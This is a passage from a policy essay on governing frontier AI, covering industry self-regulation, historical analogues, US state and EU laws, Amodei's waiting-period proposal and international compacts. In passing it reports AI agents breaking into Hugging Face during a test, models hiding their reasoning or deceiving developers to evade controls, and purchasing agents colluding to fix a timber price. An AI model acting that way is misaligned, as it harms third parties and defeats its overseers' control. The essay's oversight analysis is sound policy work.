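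Hassabis expected companies to volunteer for testing partly because it would show that they mattered. Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral notes that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September. By the end of that month, the plan no longer included the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays another report by The Information, which Stan's outlet had not verified. According to that report, the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.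 They then planned to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI themselves, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, which would partly answer Desai's question. Its enforcement powers were undecided.

Without government backing, the body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. An AI company could leave the new body, and expulsion would hurt it only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership.

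Penalties also have to be large enough to make breaches unprofitable. Suppose a developer would gain $30 million by skipping a test, and inspectors catch one breach in three. The fine would have to exceed $90 million. If inspectors catch only one breach in ten, it would have to exceed $300 million, and a company that can resign from the industry body may refuse to pay.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in finance and AI but cannot replace public oversight. The record of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, supports some caution. Both FINRA and the SEC, which oversees it, failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, although his brokerage was a FINRA member. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued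 in July that such a body's success would depend on how its founders designed it, and public oversight was one of the first features to be dropped.

Competitors who set rules together can also use them to keep others out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Cohere, a smaller developer, accused the companies of forming a cartel. The companies had suggested they might need an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

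Other officials thought that companies could cooperate on safety without an exemption. In a 2014 statement, the government assured companies that they can normally share technical information about cyber threats. It is less clear whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release a model. An agreement to slow down would help most in Gan's model, but it also most resembles a cartel's agreement to limit production.

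Governments have also encouraged these voluntary efforts. Britain's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the institute's expertise for an industry-wide standards effort without seeking to impose requirements. The newest voluntary statement is the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in September. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced them on 4 December, too recently for anyone to judge their effect.

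### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September should see much more than evaluators who receive a finished model shortly before its release. This access is increasingly important because, as the AI Security Institute warns, risks now appear earlier, during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. An evaluator who attends planning meetings could object to such a test before it starts.

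Such access also raises the question of who decides what the evaluators may publish. The company has good reasons to want a veto. A report could reveal a training method worth billions of dollars or an unfixed security flaw, and staff may speak less openly to an evaluator who might quote them. But a company with a veto could suppress the findings the public most needs, so a clean report would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Evaluators who depend on the company for continued access may also censor themselves.

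One compromise would let the company remove only specified kinds of information, such as trade secrets and unfixed flaws. The evaluators could disclose that the company had removed something and say whether they thought the removal changed the report's conclusions. Someone independent of both could settle disputes. METR's unflattering report on the Hugging Face attack suggests that evaluators can publish a fair amount, but the attack was already public by then. A company has more to gain from silence when outsiders don't know that anything went wrong.

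Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can choose its evaluators and end their access. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended independent evaluation under a framework with penalties. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee envisages evaluators with "employee-like access".

### Chemical companies that promised to improve

Industries have made similar promises before, usually after a disaster. In December 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. Public trust in the whole chemical industry fell. The American industry's trade association responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Members assessed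 their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business, because large plants usually emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others. They also gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals.

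Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. Because the whole industry was getting cleaner, members could truthfully advertise declining emissions even as they fell further behind non-members.

King and Lenox think the lack of sanctions is a likely explanation. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for improvements, much as the maker of an unsafe AI agent benefits when buyers cannot tell it from a safe one. Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so other differences between members and non-members may explain part of the result. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later tried to correct for such differences and still found that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16%.

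The same two researchers, however, estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Good advice may have been enough to get members to prevent explosions, but reducing pollution required enforcement. If AI companies behave similarly, a voluntary body could help them keep their models from deleting the companies' own databases, but could do much less for the sawmill.

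### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Few people were exposed to much radiation, but the accident frightened the public and threatened every company with a nuclear plant. By the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

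Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO worked. Teams that included experienced staff from other utilities visited each plant for about two weeks every year or two. They watched operators at work and gave the plant a grade. INPO kept the grades confidential, but it announced them at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant was badly run had to face the others whose businesses it endangered. The industry's own insurer also used the grades, so a bad one could cost a company money.

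The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows both the limits and the strength of this pressure. INPO had criticised its management for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the two top executives soon left. The regulator's power to close a plant gave the board a strong reason to listen to INPO.

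The industry's record improved a great deal. Problems triggered about seven automatic shutdowns a year at a typical American reactor in 1980, but fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees and many others consider INPO a success, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Neither INPO nor the regulator prevented a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

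INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. A few dozen utilities can watch each other more easily than a large and varied chemical industry can, and every nuclear operator joined. Another meltdown might have closed all the nuclear plants, while a dirty chemical factory did little damage to a clean one elsewhere. INPO's inspectors visited the plants in person, and they were backed by a regulator that could revoke a plant's licence.

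Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry in having few leading companies. These companies also share a reputation, as Anthropic has warned its investors. But their fates seem less closely tied so far than those of nuclear companies, since customers did not leave OpenAI in large numbers after the Hugging Face attack, let alone leave the whole industry. Regular inspection of AI companies has barely begun. According to TechCentral, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer showed that the US government could switch off a leading model overnight, but an occasional emergency order is very different from a nuclear regulator's visits to every plant.

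AI companies also face more competition than American utilities did in the 1980s. Most of those utilities had a local monopoly, and their regulated prices usually let them recover the cost of safety improvements. A plant manager could teach a utility in another state how to avoid accidents without losing customers. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods might lose its lead, so independent evaluators would probably have to inspect them instead.

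### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had successfully shared a pasture, fishery or irrigation system, sometimes for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she showed that people can sometimes preserve a common resource without government control or private ownership.

One of her examples is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village. Under a rule from 1517, no one could send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Everyone knew roughly how much hay a neighbour had, and an official could fine a farmer for sending too many cows. The official kept half of the fine, which gave him a reason to count carefully.

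Ostrom identified eight conditions that most of the lasting arrangements shared. The table compares them with the position of frontier AI in early December 2026. The judgments are approximate.

| Ostrom's condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Weak: six companies signed the accord, but Microsoft, Chinese developers and people who alter open-weight models are outside it |
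| Rules that suit local circumstances | Partly met: each company designs its own controls |
| A say in the rules for most people subject to them | Met for the leading companies, less so for smaller developers |
| Monitoring by users or people accountable to them | Beginning: evaluators at two companies, and auditors due by 31 December |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Missing from the accord and undecided for the standards body |
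| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | No procedure in the accord |
| Official recognition of the right to organise | Partly met: officials welcome cooperation on safety, but agreements on pace may be illegal |
| Several layers of organisation for larger systems | Early: company, industry and government bodies exist, but the accord covers only American companies |

The missing penalties would be the easiest of these gaps for the companies to close. They could agree to punish a first late incident report with a private warning, a second with a public warning and a third with a large fine. In Ostrom's cases, mild first penalties worked well because they reminded people of the rule and reassured everyone else that someone was watching. An extra cow on a shared pasture does little harm before an official notices it, but a first breach in AI may be the release of dangerous model weights, which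 nobody can take back. Some rules would therefore need a check before the act as well as a penalty afterwards.

The weak boundary is harder to fix. Törbel could keep strangers' cows off its pasture, but the accord's signatories cannot keep anyone from downloading an open-weight model. They also gain less from restraint if someone outside the group soon releases an equally dangerous model.

Ostrom's farmers and fishers also depended on the resource they were protecting. If the farmers of Törbel had allowed too many cows, their own cows would have gone hungry. AI companies share some dangers with everyone else, but they can meet all eight conditions and still agree on rules that leave the sawmill unprotected, because it is neither a member nor a customer. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh's two companies preferred a race with a 5% yearly risk of disaster.

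AI companies have largely stopped claiming that they can govern themselves. On 30 November, Amodei wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, saw no way forward without regulation.

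## Can governments secure the conditions, at home and across borders?

Amodei and Suleyman want laws because a state can do things that companies cannot do to each other. It can bind a developer that never signed a pledge and force it to hand over test results. It can require a licence before anyone releases a model, and it can shut a system down against its owner's wishes. In the sawmill's case, a competition authority, unlike the sawmill, could order both furniture makers to produce their agents' messages and then fine them for the agreement.

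A state can use such powers on AI only if its legislature has granted them. Its officials also need to know what to look for, and the developer may be in another country.

### The laws on the books

By December 2026, the European Union and California had rules for frontier developers in force. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its most demanding requirements for another year. Of the three states, California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template.

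The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* lists the resulting duties, which include evaluating the model, testing it with deliberate attacks and reporting serious incidents.

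| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Documentation; for systemic-risk models also tests, security and incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million |
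| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
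| California SB 813 | AI auditors who want the state to designate them | Proof of expertise and independence | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers | Registration and rules on independence | From 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer that refuses. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

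The American fines are much smaller by comparison. If a state catches one breach in three and can fine a company at most $3 million, the fine deters only breaches worth less than $1 million to the company. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and bad publicity might hurt the company more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers may not face a fine at all. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before final passage, requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents but sets a penalty only for the large ones.

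The state laws also leave the content of the safety framework mostly to the company, which must then follow what it wrote. A company that promises little can comply easily. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and kept its own separate safety policy, which suggests a company can treat the legal document as a formality. The Illinois auditors will have access to unredacted documents, and their pay cannot depend on their findings. But the developer will choose and pay them, and they will mainly check whether the developer did what the act and its own framework require.

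Illinois's rules do cover models before release. Large developers will have to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An official could then learn about a dangerous model that a company has decided not to sell but still uses to build its successor.

### What counts as an incident

How much anyone learns from these laws depends on how they define a critical safety incident. Illinois lists four kinds. Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that injures or kills someone, loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, for which Illinois uses the same thresholds as California. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

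OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in injured nobody and apparently did far less damage than the $1 billion threshold, so it would count only if the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes. The hidden reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI employees reportedly observed fits that description better. The act's definition would exclude most near misses, even though pilots' reports to NASA were so useful because they covered near misses.

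The reports will also stay largely secret. Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law, and the first public summary is due by January 2029. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but until the summary is published, other developers will learn little from the reports unless officials warn them directly.

The table checks the laws against the six background conditions.

| Condition | In force in December 2026 | Passed, but not yet in force | Still missing |
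|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum safeguards | EU duties for systemic-risk models; in California, each large developer's own framework | The same approach in New York and Illinois | A common American minimum |
| Shared knowledge of tests and incidents | Incident reports in the EU and California; published test summaries in California | Faster reports in New York and Illinois; audits in Illinois | Reports of most near misses |
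| Traceability | Documentation of models | Registers of large developers | A way for a stranger to find out who runs an agent |
| Hardened targets | Rules on protecting the developer's own systems and weights | More of the same | Duties for the makers of software that agents attack |
| Liability and compensation | Ordinary liability law | No right for victims to sue under the Illinois act | Compulsory insurance or a fund for victims |
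| Authority and means to halt a system | The European Commission's power over models on the EU market | None in the three state laws, which rely on fines | A general American power, and any means of recalling downloaded copies |

Under the Illinois register, no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement. This is a little like a licence, but the act doesn't let officials reject a statement because the model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

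### A new Congress and an old veto

The federal government had no comparable law. President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, and in September he signed the White House Accord, which is also voluntary.

The elections in November changed Congress more than the presidency. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter AI regulation, reports that the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all agreed. Wiblin thinks they could get those votes, because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action on AI.

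Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Wiblin describes several ways Congress could still make progress. It could attach AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill, or pass measures popular enough to survive a veto. It could also question companies under oath about which models they are training and whether they have withheld embarrassing test results. Hearings don't need the president's signature, so Congress could start compelling disclosure early in 2027 even if it could not pass a safety standard.

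Critics often say that lawmaking is too slow for AI, and there is considerable evidence for this. Illinois passed its act in July 2026 but won't require audits until 2028. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A legislature can partly solve this by writing the duty into law and letting an agency set and revise the details, so that it doesn't have to vote again each time a test goes out of date. But Congress would still have to create the agency's powers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime.

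### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five parts, which Common Dreams, a progressive news site, summarises:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
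- A company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that complied would remain liable for harm it carelessly caused.

The waiting period is the newest idea. It responds to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps the process from speeding up without limit and gives people time to study each model.

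Suppose a company takes 90 days to build a model with its predecessor's help. It can produce about four generations a year, and a rule requiring a 90-day wait before starting each new model would reduce this to two. If automation later cut the building time to ten days, the company could produce 36 generations a year without the rule but only three or four with it. The rule therefore slows development more as building time falls.

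The plan limits the number of model generations but not how much each one improves. Four generations a year could still bring very fast progress if each were a big improvement, and the previous model could keep working during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A company might also describe a new model as an update to an old one, so somebody would have to decide what counts as new.

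Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days and exempts safety research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If each generation took ten days to build, that would allow 15 a year. Anthropic's rule is much weaker than the one its chief executive thinks everybody should follow, which is some evidence that a company facing competitors won't adopt the longer wait without a law.

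### Officials who can tell whether a model is safe

A government that can block unsafe models needs people who can recognise them. The federal centre that would probably do the testing receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. California might spend about as much just to run a register of AI auditors, which its government estimated in 2025 would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

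More money would help, and developers could provide it. Illinois will charge large developers the cost of administering its act. If ten developers split a budget of $200 million equally, each would pay $20 million. Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the companies.

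A bigger budget alone would not resolve an objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could merely make companies look respectable while they continue as before.

How serious this is depends on who bears the burden of proof. When a model's risks are uncertain, it will be released if the government must prove it dangerous before blocking it, and delayed if the developer must first prove it safe enough. Medicines regulators put the burden on the developer for new drugs, which prevents some disasters but also keeps some good drugs from patients for years. The case for doing the same with the most capable AI models seems strong, because the developer knows more and a mistaken release may be irreversible. The same rule would be excessive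 for a chatbot that recommends paint colours.

### Who restrains the officials?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He has a point, because a government with unlimited power to block models could use safety as a pretext to threaten the next release of a company that had defied it, as Anthropic did over military uses of its technology.

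The shutdown of Fable 5 showed that the US government already has some power of this kind, so a statute could limit that power as well as extend it. It could, for example, require officials to give written reasons and make an emergency order lapse after 14 days unless a judge renewed it. The order would take effect before the hearing, because waiting for a court could make it useless. A company could be compensated for two weeks of sales lost to a mistaken order, but nobody could retrieve dangerous weights once the company had published them.

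These limits would work less well for longer decisions. Under Amodei's plan, a qualified agency could extend the waiting period, and a judge may not know enough to tell whether another 60 days is reasonable. Published criteria and technical advisers to the court would help, though they wouldn't make the decision easy.

### Fixed costs and small adapted models

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning firms shape the rules to their own advantage. In the Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, he argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

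If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 2% for one with $500 million, and all of it for a start-up with $10 million. Applying the same rule to all three would protect the largest. But the state laws put their most expensive duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, which answers much of the objection. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) similarly proposed exempting models below a high capability threshold from licences and audits.

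Exempting small firms doesn't solve the problem of altered open-weight models. Inspecting 10,000 of them at $50,000 each would cost $500 million, and new ones would appear before the inspectors had finished. A regulator could instead check the original model before its developer publishes the weights. It would have to test the model with its refusals removed, since somebody will probably remove them.

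Most adapted models need no regulation beyond the ordinary law that applies to their use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that alters a model counts as its developer only if the alteration takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The furniture maker would fall far below that threshold, but competition law would still forbid its agent's deal. Sacks is right that licensing every custom model would be unworkable, but his objection is much weaker against licensing only the few original models whose release could do great damage.

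Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says that Anthropic's lobbyists had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent, so a model whose risks were uncertain would have been released. Bullock suggests testing Amodei's sincerity by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

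Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies are calling for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models undercut them on price. She also thinks the companies' worries about safety are real. A self-interested company's proposal may still be good policy, but legislators should check whether it would let a new competitor enter the market by meeting the same safety standard.

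### Shared limits or a ban

OpenAI's November memo proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could rise as safety techniques improve. It argues that we might be unable to control even a system that shares our aims if it were vastly beyond our understanding. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the memo does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment.

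According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its system became much better at solving problems. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

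Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want stricter limits. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

An advantage of a ban is that it gives companies less to negotiate. Under case-by-case approval, a developer with a finished model worth billions of dollars can press officials to require one more test instead of refusing approval. A ban is also easier to explain, and Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the popular demand if another serious incident occurs.

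But officials would still need to know which systems the ban covers. AI systems already surpass people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others that people find easy, and developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. An enforceable ban would probably have to rely on a proxy, such as a limit on computing power or a set of test scores. That would make it resemble OpenAI's proposal in practice. The remaining disagreement is over whether the limit may ever rise and who decides.

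Amodei rejects a pause or ban partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, his real objection is to acting alone, and an international agreement could remove it. Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, which would still be reasons against a pause if every country joined.

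### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a different way to make up for governments' lack of expertise. The state would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company above a certain size would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete for customers, and the state would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

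A private regulator could pay engineers more than a government can, and change its methods without waiting for a new law. Competition would reward regulators that prevented accidents at a lower cost, for example by inventing software to monitor agents' messages automatically. If several countries licensed the same regulator, a company could meet all their requirements at once.

The main danger is that the regulators compete by being lenient. If a strict regulator's precautions cost a developer $8 million a year and a lax one's cost $3 million, the developer saves $5 million a year by choosing the lax one. The state is supposed to notice the difference in results, but major accidents may be too rare to reveal it. Suppose the strict regulator's customers have a 1% chance each year of causing a major accident and the lax one's have a 10% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95%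 chance of a clean record, and the lax one has a 59% chance. The state would also need to examine near misses and repeat some of the regulators' tests, so it would still need its own experts.

An experiment in India suggests that auditors report more honestly when the firms they audit don't choose or pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Many of these auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.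 Judging an AI model is harder than measuring pollution, but an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has much the same motive to report favorable results.

California comes closest to such a market. Under the final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result, and the state can suspend those that are careless or have conflicts of interest.

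The law leaves out the provisions that would make these organisations regulators. No company has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the arrangement voluntary. The state also doesn't set an outcome for the organisations to achieve. In earlier drafts, a state commission would have set both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a summary by the California State Assembly, and developers of certified models could have received protection from lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final version, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

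From 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register before they sell covered audits and to avoid financial ties that would impair their judgment, and it will bar them from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Members of the public will be able to report misconduct. Illinois will compel audits but has no list of approved auditors. A developer could hire a Californian organisation with tested expertise for its mandatory Illinois audit, but the developer would still be choosing its own auditor.

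### Why one country's rules leave gaps

Amodei's waiting period would bind companies in the United States, which he thinks are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If it delayed each generation of American models by 90 days and Chinese developers kept to their own schedule, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers rely on learning from American models, since they would slow down too.

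The United States can slow foreign developers without their consent by restricting exports of advanced chips, because chips are physical objects that have to cross a border. Amodei supports three bills to tighten these controls. Tighter controls would delay those developers, but they would not affect models that are already public, and they might make China less willing to cooperate on safety.

A government with a large market can also influence foreign developers by setting conditions for selling there. A developer anywhere in the world must follow the AI Act to sell a general-purpose model in the EU. But it may choose not to sell there, and people in Europe can still download an open-weight model from a website hosted elsewhere. A smaller country has little such influence, because a developer would lose little revenue by staying out of its market.

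Ronzoni (2009), in *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice*, extends Rawls's idea of background justice to relations between states. She asks whether states and companies now interact in ways that make institutions subject to principles of justice necessary, which she thinks is more important than philosophers' earlier debate about whether the world already has such institutions. They may be necessary when some parties have far more bargaining power than others, even if everyone follows the existing rules. Tax competition is one of her examples. A country that cuts its taxes to attract companies puts pressure on its neighbours to do the same, and they may end up unable to raise the money their citizens want to spend on schools.

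AI safety rules could go the same way. Suppose three countries each want developers to test new models for six weeks. A company offers to build a $10 billion data centre in whichever country requires only two weeks. Each government would keep the six-week rule if the others did, but none wants to lose the investment, so all three settle on two weeks. The poorest country probably gives way first because it needs the money most. All three governments have acted legally, but their people end up with a weaker rule than they wanted.

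Competition between countries can also get rid of pointless rules, and two weeks of testing will sometimes be enough. Ronzoni's concern applies when governments give up a protection that they still consider necessary. The case for common rules is even stronger if the harm crosses borders, because a badly tested model may also harm people in a fourth country that has no AI industry and no part in the bargain.

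On this view, the lack of an international regulator does not excuse a government from acting. Competitive pressure between states gives them a reason to create one, or at least to agree on minimum standards that none of them will undercut.

### A hotline and a compact

Governments have so far talked about securing these conditions more than they have acted. In September 2026, the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomes. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing might have thought the US government was responsible until OpenAI identified the agents days later.

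A hotline doesn't let either government stop the other's companies, and each government can share only what it knows. Without a federal requirement to report incidents, the White House depends on what companies volunteer, what its own agencies find and what states such as Illinois choose to forward. Better domestic reporting rules would make the hotline more useful.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", among the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, countries would agree that people must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The AI Security Institute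 is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

The institute had warned Burnham in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. He hopes to conclude the compact at a leaders' summit in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long, The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

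Earlier promises give some reason for doubt. At Britain's first AI safety summit, in 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China agreed to work towards shared responsibility for AI risks. The Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that binding rules were not among the summit's goals. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the party had not introduced a bill more than a year after winning the election. Britain would have more influence over other countries if it had such a law.

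The G20 also cannot enforce the compact, because it works by consensus and has no inspectors or courts. The compact would bind companies only if each member passed its own law. Trump opposes international guardrails, and his government could refuse to sign or agree only to vague wording.

An enforceable treaty would need a way to check that countries keep it. OpenAI's 2023 proposal followed the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and account for uranium. Inspectors could similarly monitor the training of the largest models, which requires huge data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Finished models would be much harder to monitor, because copying the weights takes minutes and a small model can run on an ordinary office computer.

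## Who should set the rules where AI agents deal with one another?

An inspector visiting a data centre can find out that a company is training a large model, but not how thousands of copies of that model will deal with one another once businesses deploy them. The two purchasing agents that fixed a maximum timber price belonged to different firms, and neither firm had any say over the other's agent.

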